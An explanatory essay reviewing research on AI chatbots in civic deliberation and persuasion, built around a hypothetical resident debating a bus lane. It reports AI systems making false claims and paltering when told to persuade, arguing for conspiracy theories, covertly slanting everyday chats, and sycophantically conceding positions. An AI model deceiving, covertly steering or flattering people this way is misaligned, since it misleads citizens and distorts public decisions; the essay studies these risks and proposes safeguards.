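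Perhaps neither explanation is needed, because the people in the polls and the people in the chats were different to begin with. They weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. The polls drew random samples of the public, while the chats used members of an online panel several years later. If Democrats and Republicans on the panel started closer together, they had less of a gap to close. Public debate had also changed. The researchers left out immigration for that reason, but they kept questions about chatbots from 2023, when far fewer people had used one. The travel group shows what happens when people just answer the same questions twice, but it can't correct for differences between the poll and chat participants.

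Software moderated some of the polls, including the 2021 poll on climate and energy with its 104 video groups, so the comparison is not strictly between humans and machines. At several points the software asked each group to decide whether it had discussed a proposal enough. Fishkin and colleagues report that participants rated the software at least as highly as people had rated human moderators in other projects. The participants still supplied the arguments and heard each other make them.

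### Seven minutes with a chatbot before the group meets

A town can use both chatbot conversations and group discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an LLM first makes people better at talking to each other. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and MIT, ran an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three.

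Everyone read a short factual introduction to one policy, such as a work requirement for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or the use of live facial recognition by the police. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities, which the researchers assigned at random:

- **Chatbot.** Participants talked through their view with an LLM.
- **Writing.** Participants wrote about their view alone. They had the same prompts as the chatbot group: what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how somebody who disagreed might reason.
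- **Video.** Participants watched an unrelated YouTube video.

Finally, each person joined two others who had done the same activity for a ten-minute text discussion, with no AI and no moderator.

The chatbot's role was to ask questions. The researchers instructed it to stay neutral, reply in two or three sentences, and ask how the policy would work in practice when that seemed useful. It could raise a competing consideration but was not to present one objection after another, because that might feel adversarial and make people defensive.

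Li and colleagues graded the discussions with an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists published in 2003 for coding political debates. The index rates each message on seven points:

- whether the writer responds to other people
- how fully the writer justifies a claim
- whether the writer appeals to the common good
- how the writer treats the groups that the policy affects
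- how the writer treats other people's proposals
- how the writer treats counterarguments
- whether the writer looks for agreement

In a discussion of the bus lane, "I'm against it" would score zero for response, justification, counterarguments and agreement. Suppose Denise wrote: "You're right that the nurses need to get home. But the buses lose their time at the bridge, so a lane here won't speed them up. Could we put the lane there and a loading bay here?" She would probably earn eight of the nine points available on these four items, losing one because she gave only one complete justification. A group's score is the average over its relevant messages, so the group can't raise it just by writing more.

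Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot scored modestly higher than groups that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31) and groups that had written alone (*d* = 0.27). About 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group; it would have been 50% if the chatbot had made no difference. Writing alone did not detectably improve scores over the video, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions. This is some evidence against the idea of deliberation within, at least when people get only a list of questions.

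The benefit seemed to depend on disagreement within the group. In the 303 groups with people on opposite sides, the advantage over the video was *d* = 0.38. In the 88 groups without opposing sides, it was close to zero, though the estimate is imprecise with so few groups. A council could therefore make sure each group includes both supporters and opponents of the lane.

The LLM that talked to the participants, Google's Gemma 4, also graded the messages. If participants picked up phrases or habits of argument from it, their scores may be higher partly for that reason. The researchers had another Google model grade everything again, and its group scores agreed closely with Gemma's (a correlation of 0.88). They also had people grade 108 of the 10,486 messages. On the 89 that both the people and Gemma marked as relevant, their total scores correlated at 0.70, which is reasonable. But on respect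 for the groups that a policy affects, the correlation was only 0.05. The total score is therefore more trustworthy than some of its parts, and a larger human check would make the result more convincing.

The experiment also measured opinion change separately for the chatbot and the discussion. During the seven minutes, people with the chatbot moved by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.24 for people watching the video. The video group's figure is a rough measure of how much answers vary when people answer the same question twice. In the discussion that followed, the chatbot group moved by another 0.55 points and the video group by 0.70. The total change from start to finish was almost equal, at 0.73 for the chatbot group and 0.79 for the video group. These totals are smaller than the sum of the two stages because some people moved one way and then back. Talking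 to the chatbot apparently brought forward some of the change that discussion would have caused anyway, but the discussion still moved people more than the chatbot had.

People's attitudes to their opponents followed a similar pattern. Straight after the activity, the chatbot group reported slightly more empathy with the other side (*d* = 0.15) and slightly more understanding of its reasons (*d* = 0.17) than the writing group did. Most of the differences between the activities disappeared after the group discussion. Li and colleagues suspect that the chatbot had already given people part of what the others later got from the discussion.

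This makes the chatbot look useful as preparation, the role CONSIDER's designers intended for their tool but hadn't tested. But no group in the experiment talked for seventeen minutes instead of ten, so a council can't tell whether residents would gain as much from spending the seven chatbot minutes talking to each other. It also can't tell what happens when only one person in a group of three has prepared, which is likely in a real town.

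Adding a discussion requires some of the scheduling that private chats avoid, but perhaps not much. Participants waited online for up to fifteen minutes until the software could form a group. Denise's three thousand neighbours would make a thousand groups of three, and groups like these don't need facilitators.

### Rooms of people, and rooms with one human and two LLMs

One experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether LLMs could replace the other people in a discussion without losing whatever those people add. The study was designed for a different purpose, as part of research on AI safety via debate. This is the proposal that humans could supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them argue opposite sides while a human judges.

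Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technical subject and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or had only paid for research and then lost interest. Participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Some went on to discuss the question in a chat room and answered a third time. In the human rooms, two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. In the mixed rooms, one person talked with two older LLMs, each of which argued for one of the statements. The researchers didn't tell participants whom or what they would be talking to.

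| | Human rooms (127 people) | Mixed rooms (105 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the debate | 52.0% | 50.5% |
| Correct after reading the debate | 63.0% | 54.3% |
| Correct after discussion | 62.2% | 57.1% |
| Confidence before discussion | 65.8 | 71.1 |
| Confidence after discussion | 71.1 | 76.1 |

Discussion did not significantly change accuracy in either the human or the mixed rooms, though confidence rose by about five points in both. In the human rooms, six people switched to the correct statement and seven switched away from it. In the mixed rooms, nine switched to it and six switched away.

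These results do not show that LLMs can replace the other people in a discussion. Both sets of participants had read the same kind of debates, but accuracy had already risen by 11 points in one set and by 4 in the other before anyone entered a room, so differences of a few points between the rooms mean little. The researchers also generated the LLMs' opening arguments in advance and always put one LLM on each side, whereas the people in a human room might all have agreed.

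Discussion may help less when everyone has the same evidence. Everyone in a room had read the same debate on an unfamiliar subject, so most of them had nothing new to tell the others. Carro and colleagues also put people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three and took a majority vote without discussion. The vote was correct 62.5% of the time, about the same as the share of people who were right after a real discussion. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts groups and the other counts individuals. But if residents all have the same evidence and only need to judge it, a town might lose little by having them think separately and then vote.

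The arrangement most like Denise's session did worst. In another part of the study, 80 people questioned a single LLM that was arguing for one of the two statements, which might be the false one. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while their confidence rose from 57 to 73. Among participants who read a debate between two LLMs and had no discussion, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. In the one-to-one conversation, there was no rival LLM to point out mistakes, and the participants knew too little about the subject to spot them. Denise can more easily spot mistakes about her own street, but she may need a second source to check the counterpart's claims about hospital shifts or traffic modelling.

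### When each person holds part of the answer

Residents of a town have different evidence. Denise knows where the buses get stuck, the nurse knows when her shift ends, and a driver may know the lights at the bridge are badly timed. Psychologists study this with a hidden-profile task, in which a group can find the best option only by combining facts that different members hold.

In Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten attributes, rated average, good or exceptional, and the best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members saw four of the attributes, and each member privately saw two of the other six. The researchers arranged the facts so that each member's information made a different candidate look best.

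People do badly at such tasks because they keep discussing what everybody already knows. They also lose track of details, fail to draw out quiet members and settle too early on a favourite. The researchers built an LLM facilitator that could address the last three problems by summarising the discussion, prompting somebody who had said little, or arguing for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. Whenever new messages arrived, one copy of GPT-5 rated how helpful each of these steps would be from 0 to 100. If the highest score was above 70, another copy wrote the message. The facilitator never saw the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't give the group the answer.

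A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had one that wrote to the whole group, and in the remaining third each member had a facilitator whose messages only that member could see. All the groups discussed the candidates in a shared chat, so the experiment didn't test entirely private conversations.

| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Group facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | 32.6% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
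| Private facts shared about the best candidate (out of six) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Both kinds of facilitation helped, and 26 of 46 groups found the right answer with each. With so few groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points or more between them.

Private and group facilitators may have helped in different ways. Groups with private facilitators repeated the public facts about half as often as groups without a facilitator, after allowing for how much they talked. But only the group facilitator clearly increased how many private facts people shared. Córdova and colleagues speculate that a private facilitator helps people act on facts already shared, for instance by repeating one they were inclined to ignore. The difference in sharing between the two kinds of facilitation could be due to chance, so it needs further research before designers rely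 on it.

### What private conversations don't pass on

In the hiring task, each member's facts favour a different candidate, so three people who talked only to software and learned nothing from one another would vote for three different candidates. The task is designed so that no group could reach the right answer without a return path or a synthesis, however well the software helped each person think.

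For collecting facts, a set of private interviews could be better than a discussion if software combined the answers. If an AI system interviewed each member, the software would have all ten attributes for every candidate and would only need to count the exceptional ones. That should work better than the real groups, whose members brought up about two of the six private facts about the best candidate even with help.

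But the rules of the task specify which facts matter, so the interviewer would know what to ask. Nobody had told the software to ask Denise about the junction. She mentioned it because the software had told her that the evening bus takes 25 minutes to cross town. If the nurse had been listening, she might have added that the bus waits through three changes of the lights, and the driver might have explained why. In a conversation, one person's remark can remind another of something that no questionnaire would have covered. Separate chats can't do this unless the software passes Denise's remark to the nurse while she can still answer.

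People in private conversations also don't know what others have heard. Participants rated the group facilitator higher than the private ones on seven of eight questions, with the largest difference in how much it felt like working together. One person with a private facilitator wished that the messages were "universal info between all participants". At a public meeting, Denise can see that the supporters of the lane have heard about the junction, and they know that she knows, so they can't easily ignore it. If the software mentions it to each of them in private, she can't tell whether they have heard it or what they replied. The council could restore some of this shared knowledge by publishing the objections the software raised and how many people heard each one.

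Meta-consensus is harder to restore. Theorists use the term for agreement about which values and considerations matter to a decision, among people who may still disagree about the decision itself. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that it comes from people reasoning together and adopting parts of each other's arguments. A summary that everybody accepts may not reflect meta-consensus, because an LLM may just have found wording that appeals to people with very different starting points. Shopkeepers and nurses could all approve the same summary without either group accepting that the other's concern matters to the decision.

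Simulated neighbours don't yet seem to solve this problem. The paper compares groups of LLMs with groups of people and finds that the LLMs start with about a third as much diversity of views. As they talk, the LLMs' views stay the same or move apart, while people's views converge. In a pilot, giving the LLMs different personas didn't make them behave like human groups. A counterpart could still play the nurse well enough to teach Denise something, but it would draw on a narrower range of views than the town has, and the real nurse would learn nothing from the conversation.

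## Persuasion experiments: how far the system shapes what people think

Denise moved her mark from 1 to 3, and the council needs to know why. She may have learned that the evening bus takes 25 minutes to cross town and decided that this mattered. That would be persuasion by good reasons, which is the session's purpose. Or the software may have described the passengers' troubles more vividly than the shopkeepers', because of a bias from its training that neither the council nor the developer chose. That would be steering, a shift in people's views caused by the system's biases or design, whether or not anyone intended it. Or the software may have invented a study in which bus lanes doubled shops' takings. That would be manipulation, because it changed her mind by deceiving her.

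A survey before and after the session would record the same two-point shift whether the software persuaded people with reasons, steered them, or manipulated them, so researchers need other tests. To test the role of reasons, they can have the software argue without evidence. If people still change their minds, something else persuaded them. To detect steering, researchers can tell the software to stay neutral, run it with many people, and compare the average shift with that of a control group or a different model. To detect manipulation, they can check the software's claims and then tell participants which ones were false or misleading. People who changed their minds for good reasons should mostly keep their new views, while people the software deceived should mostly drop them.

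The boundaries aren't sharp. AIhub reports a warning from David Rand, who co-authored several of the experiments below, that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A counterpart could list every town where a bus lane worked and none where it failed without writing anything false. Whether that is steering or manipulation depends on whether somebody arranged it.

### Facts, and how many of them

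Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with an LLM that argued for a position the researchers chose. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged nine minutes and typically shifted opinion by about 9 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

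The researchers also compared 19 LLMs, eight styles of argument and several kinds of training. In the table, "post-training" means the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large amount of text.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with only "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
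| Ten times as much computing in the model's original training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The last row should reassure anyone who fears that the software will exploit what Denise tells it about herself. But even a chatbot with no profile of her would respond to what she typed, so all these conversations were already somewhat personal. The number of facts mattered more than personalization. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while appeals to people's moral values were less persuasive than the plain instruction.

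Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. For the newer GPT-4o, 78% of claims were rated accurate under other instructions, but only 62% when it was told to argue from information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with the most persuasive combination of features would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

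Human experts can't produce claims this quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with champion debaters who had been paid to research the issues for about eight hours. The AI still shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

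Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had "lied or made things up". A council could reduce the persuasive pressure by limiting its counterpart to about 50 words per reply. This would also give Denise time to think about each claim, though she would learn fewer facts. The persuasive effect faded from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 five to ten months later, but a council that collects ratings the same evening would get them while the effect is near its peak.

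### When the evidence is on the wrong side

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed that a conversation with an LLM could make people much less sure of a conspiracy theory they believed. The effects in their two experiments (*d* = 0.79 and 1.15) were larger than any in the framing experiments. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they then changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it worked.

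With the full version, average confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6 out of 100. It fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. No other change made a clear difference. Confidence fell by 11.6 points when they told the model to inform rather than persuade, by 11.9 when participants thought of the exchange as a debate, and by 9.1 when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so some of these changes may have had smaller effects. In a second experiment, one tailored message lowered confidence by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated.

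This is good evidence that people were responding to arguments and not just to a friendly or impressive machine. It doesn't show that they were responding to the truth, because the evidence supported the true position.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, separated the two. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an LLM to argue for or against it. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o.

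| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, with permission to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at spreading the theories as at refuting them. People also rated the misleading chatbot as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger, so it would have scored higher on a satisfaction survey.

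Participants who had heard the case for a theory then learned from the researchers that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. With the version without safeguards, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended lower than it had started. By the test above, this looks like manipulation, but the second conversation also argued against the theory, so some of the fall was probably ordinary persuasion.

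Asking the model to be accurate cut its power to mislead by about two-thirds without clearly weakening its power to correct. This safeguard takes little effort, and any council should use it. Most of the deception that remains is paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, which a fact-checker can't catch by checking one sentence at a time. The choice of model matters too. In a fourth experiment, researchers told several models to argue for the theory. GPT-5.2 did so in only about a fifth of its conversations, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did so in 88% to 97%.

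That experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory greatly reduced the proportion of people who would publicly support it. Arguments for a theory raised that proportion by less than nine percentage points with every model, even where they had raised private belief a good deal. People seem to be more careful about what they would say in public, though nobody in the experiment posted anything. If the same holds for a town, publishing residents' paragraphs might filter out some of the false beliefs that private ratings would record.

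### Elections and everyday chatbots

Findings about conspiracy theories may not apply to a question like a bus lane, and people's political loyalties might be harder to shift. In December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which covers the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to an LLM that argued for one of the top two candidates. The conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven newer models had a similar advantage over campaign advertisements on two issues.

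All these experiments guaranteed that the conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when it might not. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the subject never came up for four in ten people in the group. In another group, a single conversation that openly argued against the person's view moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

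The result is reassuring about everyday chatbots but less reassuring about a council's chatbot, because a deliberation gives every participant a sustained conversation on a chosen issue. A side experiment in the same study is closer to Denise's situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They had secretly told it to present social media favourably to some participants, chosen at random, and it gave the others a balanced account. The slanted version made people's views of social media more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can change people's views when they have agreed to talk about the subject, even if it has little effect when they have come for help with something else.

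### Leanings nobody chose

Somebody wrote the slant into that chatbot, but *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found shifts that nobody had asked for. In two experiments with 879 people, groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide a budget among three charities, and their answers decided how the researchers gave away $7,200. In the larger experiment, each group had one round without a facilitator, one with an LLM that summarised the discussion, and one with an LLM that stepped in when it detected a problem, such as people agreeing without giving reasons.

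The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points smaller with the second kind of facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points smaller with the summariser. In the transcripts, the LLMs often restated splits that one participant had proposed, including unusual ones. This could explain the smaller shares, because a number may look more official once a facilitator has repeated it.

Neither facilitator significantly improved agreement, which was already high without one. People still preferred the rounds with an LLM. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although participants did not share turns any more evenly.

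The researchers looked for these shifts only in an exploratory analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators, a few differences would appear by chance. The largest shifts are hard to dismiss as chance (*p* < 0.001). No group had a human facilitator for comparison, and a human might also have repeated odd proposals.

A model can also argue better for one side than the other without being told to. In the basic-income experiment, chatbots meant to favour the policy mentioned it in an average of 3.0 conversations per person, compared with 1.8 for those meant to oppose it. The favourable arguments were often unqualified, while the unfavourable ones often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubt. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary on the election study quoted by Nature Asia (2025), warn that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'"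 even when the models are told to be truthful. If Denise and the nurse each argued with an AI opponent, one could therefore face a better opponent than the other.

An LLM's fluency can also hide how narrow its range of arguments is. *The Deliberative Deficit* reviews 1,980 simulated discussions among groups of five LLM agents, on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents justified their views and respected each other about as well as people do. However, the discussions did little to build meta-consensus, and the gains were mostly on practical questions, not ethical ones. An LLM can still supply arguments that a group has missed, as the bot that Vuk and colleagues tested did. But a council that judges an AI system only by how reasonable it sounds won't find out which arguments the system never makes.

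### An opponent that gives way

The AI can also fail in the opposite way, by no longer arguing against the person's view. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 Americans to consider everyday controversies, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which began on the opposite side. Others read a statement against their view and could search the web.

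People who debated an ordinary chatbot shifted their views by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale, and those whose chatbot had personal information about them shifted by 0.93. People who read instead of debating shifted by 0.75, so debating added little or nothing. The chatbots' own positions moved further, by 1.19 points for the ordinary chatbot and 1.48 for the personalised one. The gap between the person's position and the chatbot's shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7, and participants noticed this but underestimated how much it had shrunk.

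The chatbot's position shifted after about 40% of messages that contained a personal story and about 41% of those that contained a logical argument. An opponent should give way to a good argument, as Denise's did over the cement, but not just because somebody mentions a bad day at work. The figures for how far the chatbot moved are less reliable than those for people, because the researchers measured its final position by asking it to rate its own opinion after the conversation. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the persuasion experiments show that firm instructions can make an LLM hold its position.

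If the counterpart concedes to everyone, Denise becomes more certain that the lane is a mistake, and its supporters also become more certain of their view. Something similar may have happened in the *DeliberationBench* chats. Writing the opponent's profile beforehand, as CONSIDER does, should help prevent this.

### Two hundred facilitators or one model

A human facilitator has leanings too. The difference is in how they add up. Suppose that 200 facilitators each lead an equal share of the residents, and each unintentionally pushes ratings of the lane up or down on a scale from 0 to 100. If the pushes are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, the average push across *N* facilitators has a standard deviation of

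σ / √*N*.

With σ = 2 and *N* = 200, this is about 0.14 points, so the town's average hardly moves even if some residents had a badly slanted discussion.

Suppose instead that one model talks to everyone and pushes each person up by 2 points. A push of that size would be ordinary for a single facilitator, but here it moves the town's average by the full 2 points, about 14 times as much as the 200 facilitators typically would. If the average would otherwise have been 49 and the council needs 50 to go ahead, the model's push raises it to 51 and changes the outcome.

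Recruiting more residents reduces random sampling error but not the 2-point push. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30, the sampling error in the average is about 0.55 points with 3,000 people and 0.3 with 10,000. A larger turnout therefore makes the council more confident in an average that is still shifted by 2 points.

This comparison is too kind to the facilitators, who may have attended the same training course and read the same newspapers. If their pushes have a correlation of ρ with one another, the standard deviation of the average becomes

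σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*).

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it from 0.14 to 0.65, so one model does about three times as much damage instead of 14 times. A single model also has the advantage of giving the council only one source of bias to measure.

The 2 points are an assumption, and real leanings could be larger or smaller. The shift of 5.5 percentage points in the charity experiment shows that more than 2 points is possible on a particular question. The secret slant in the social media test would equal about 5 points on this scale, but someone added it deliberately. The human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments differed in their effect by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. But that figure measures skill at arguing for an assigned side, so it is weak evidence of how far facilitators who try to be neutral would drift.

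### What would remove the two points

A council could divide residents at random among several models. If the models' leanings were independent, with the same standard deviation of 2 points, using four of them would halve the typical error to 1 point. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so the leanings are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the typical error would be 1.6 points with four models and 1.4 even with an unlimited number. *The Deliberative Deficit* describes the differences between model families as minor, which is a reason to expect a high correlation. Dividing residents can also help the council detect steering. If people who talked to one model end up clearly more favourable to the lane than people who talked to another, at least one of the models is steering, though this comparison can't reveal a leaning that all the models share.

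If the software argues against each person's view, its effects in the two directions should cancel only if both sides are equally persuasive. In the open conversations about basic income, the chatbot moved supporters 0.42 standard deviations toward opposition and opponents 0.22 toward support. In a town split evenly between the two groups, a rule that the software must argue against everyone would lower average support by 0.10 standard deviations, or 3 points on the scale above. Velez and colleagues compared these groups only after seeing the data, so the figures may not hold elsewhere, but a council should test for such an imbalance before relying on the rule. Giving each resident both cases would also let one side expose the other's mistakes, which people missed when they questioned a single LLM in Carro and colleagues' study.

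Publishing the prompt would show whether the council had told the software to promote the lane, but not whether the model leans one way because of its training. Post-training alone made two versions of GPT-4o differ by 3.5 points in persuasiveness and by about 12.5 percentage points in the share of accurate claims. The council should at least publish the exact version of the model and keep using it until the process ends. Velez and colleagues also suggest independent audits of what chatbots write. An auditor could send the counterpart two versions of the same conversation, one from a shopkeeper who opposes the lane and one from a passenger who supports it, and compare how many claims it makes, how many are true and how much it concedes.

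A warning to residents would help less. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a short message telling people that the LLM was biased against their party reduced the LLM's persuasive effect by 28%. If a warning reduced the effect of an unintended leaning by the same proportion, 1.4 of the 2 points would remain. The warning would also make people discount good arguments as much as bad ones.

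The council can measure the system's influence directly with a control group. It could give a random half of the residents a page with the same arguments instead of the counterpart, and any extra movement among those who chatted would come from the conversation. Some of that movement might reflect better understanding, and the council would have to read transcripts to find out. If individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference requires about 1,570 people in each half. The test would therefore need all of Denise's three thousand neighbours, and half of them would not get to argue with the counterpart. It makes more sense to run the test beforehand with paid volunteers, on several local questions, and fix the counterpart before residents use it.

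The last option is to compare the chats with a deliberative poll, as *DeliberationBench* does, though it advises against training models to match the polls. Nobody has held a deliberative poll on Denise's street, so the council would have to organise one. With 100 participants and the same variation in individual changes, the poll's average change would have a standard error of 2 points. The comparison could reveal a large push from the counterpart, but it couldn't distinguish a 2-point push from chance.

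## Deployed systems: what has been run with real publics

In most of the experiments so far, researchers paid people to talk, and nothing depended on what those people concluded. Organisations have used AI to consult large numbers of people outside the laboratory, but hardly any of their software argues with people. Instead, it interviews them, sometimes passes on what others have said, and summarises the answers. These projects are good evidence about the part of Denise's session where the software asks for her reasons, but they provide very little evidence about the part where it brings up the hospital staff.

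### We the People

We the People comes closest to the proposal. Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, ran it with the Napolitan Institute, an American polling organisation, as a conversation about freedom and equality (Napolitan Institute, 2025). Scott Rasmussen, the pollster who founded the institute, gave the number of participants as 2,409 and the quota as at least five from each of the country's 435 congressional districts, in Townhall's *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (2026).

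A recruitment firm chose US citizens to match the population by sex, age, race and political affiliation, according to Power 107's *AI polling*, a news report on the results. The organisers paid participants and told them what the AI would do. The conversation ran online for just over five weeks in September and October 2025, and each person had to complete three rounds.

1. Participants answered prompts about freedom and equality in their own words.
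2. They reacted to historic statements of those ideals.
3. They responded to other participants' views and voted them up or down.
4. AI models, with human oversight, turned the answers into short statements.
5. Participants voted on the statements. One could enter the final declaration only if the representatives of at least two-thirds of the districts approved it.

The software interviewed people and summarised what they wrote. Albergotti (2025), in *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling*, describes the method as a poll by chatbot that lets people keep talking about whatever is on their mind. The organisers don't describe the AI as taking a side, so any opposition participants met came from other participants. Private arguments with an AI provide the automated opponent that this project lacked, but they may not have its return path.

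The declaration contains 27 statements, most of which had over 80% agreement. When Rasmussen read it aloud in Philadelphia in April 2026, a woman in the audience asked what positions the same people would take on gun control, immigration and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. He replied that participants had expected to find no common ground and were shocked at how much they found, which didn't answer her question. Denise and the nurse could both approve of "Freedom is the power to make your own choices and control your own life" and still want opposite things done with the parking. *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* describes Jigsaw's plans for later conversations on "the most urgent issues of today", which would be a harder test.

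The two-thirds rule is also less demanding than it sounds. Suppose a district approves a statement when most of its five members do, and supporters are spread evenly across the country. If a fraction *p* of all participants support the statement, the chance that at least three of a district's five do is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

This reaches two-thirds when *p* is about 0.59, so the rule effectively requires about 59% support. A statement with 80% support would carry about 94% of the districts. The rule would have mattered for a divisive proposal, but most of these statements would have passed easily under almost any rule.

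### From 40% to 68%

Yasmin Green, who runs Jigsaw, told Albergotti that 40% of the project's participants said at the start that they felt heard by fellow Americans, and 68% said so after about an hour in the conversation, a net gain of roughly 670 people. The organisers also reported that 94% felt represented in the conversation and nearly 80% felt they better understood other people's points of view.

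All these figures come from organisations with a stake in the results. Jigsaw built the platform, and Rasmussen wrote in Townhall that the results "broadly confirm the main themes" of his forthcoming book. The institute has published an interactive report on the conversation, but the Napolitan News Service (2026) marks the full tables for the declaration as restricted.

Green mentioned no control group, so it's hard to say how much of the rise the conversation caused. People may have understood the question differently the second time. When first asked about feeling heard by fellow Americans, they probably thought of the country in general, but an hour later they may have thought of the strangers who had just voted on their comments. Participants also knew the project's purpose, and some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Still, 28 points is a lot to explain in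 these ways, and I'd be surprised if none of the rise were real.

The rise Green described was immediate and may not have lasted, since most of the warmer feelings in the framing experiments had gone within weeks.

Participants in the project spent 2,700 hours in the conversation and wrote 1.6 million words, or about 67 minutes and 660 words each. If each person spent twenty of those minutes reading the others at 240 words a minute, they read about 4,800 words, as much as seven people wrote. On average, then, each participant had the equivalent of only seven people reading everything they wrote, as many listeners as each member of an eight-person discussion group has.

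Software can show one of Denise's comments to hundreds of people, but then other comments get fewer readers. It can also put her point into a summary that everyone reads, but then they read the software's version of it. Either arrangement could make someone feel heard by the nation, and so could a chatbot that asks good follow-up questions.

### Software that only asks

Harmonica is an open-source tool that does hold a separate conversation with each participant. The details here come only from its makers. Its project page describes a chatbot that works inside messaging apps such as Slack, Telegram and WhatsApp. An organiser picks a template, for instance for allocating grants or writing a proposal. The chatbot then questions each participant, and an LLM looks for common themes in the answers. Harmonica's *Public Sensemaking* describes a later stage that turns transcripts into public dashboards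 and open datasets. It also describes "cross-pollination", in which the software shares a summary of one group's perspectives with another.

Harmonica's makers leave out argument on purpose. In an early wiki, *LLM-powered facilitator bot for Discord communities*, they promise a space where "no one has to argue". On an early funding page, they call the product "superfast deliberation" and say it combines people's input "without them talking to each other directly".

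Mercier and Landemore would probably not call that deliberation, since nobody has to answer an opposing view. The design avoids the risk that an opponent makes people defensive, but it may also collect less information. Denise mentioned the junction only in answer to an objection, so she would probably never have mentioned it to an interviewer that raised none, unless cross-pollination happened to show her the passengers' complaint.

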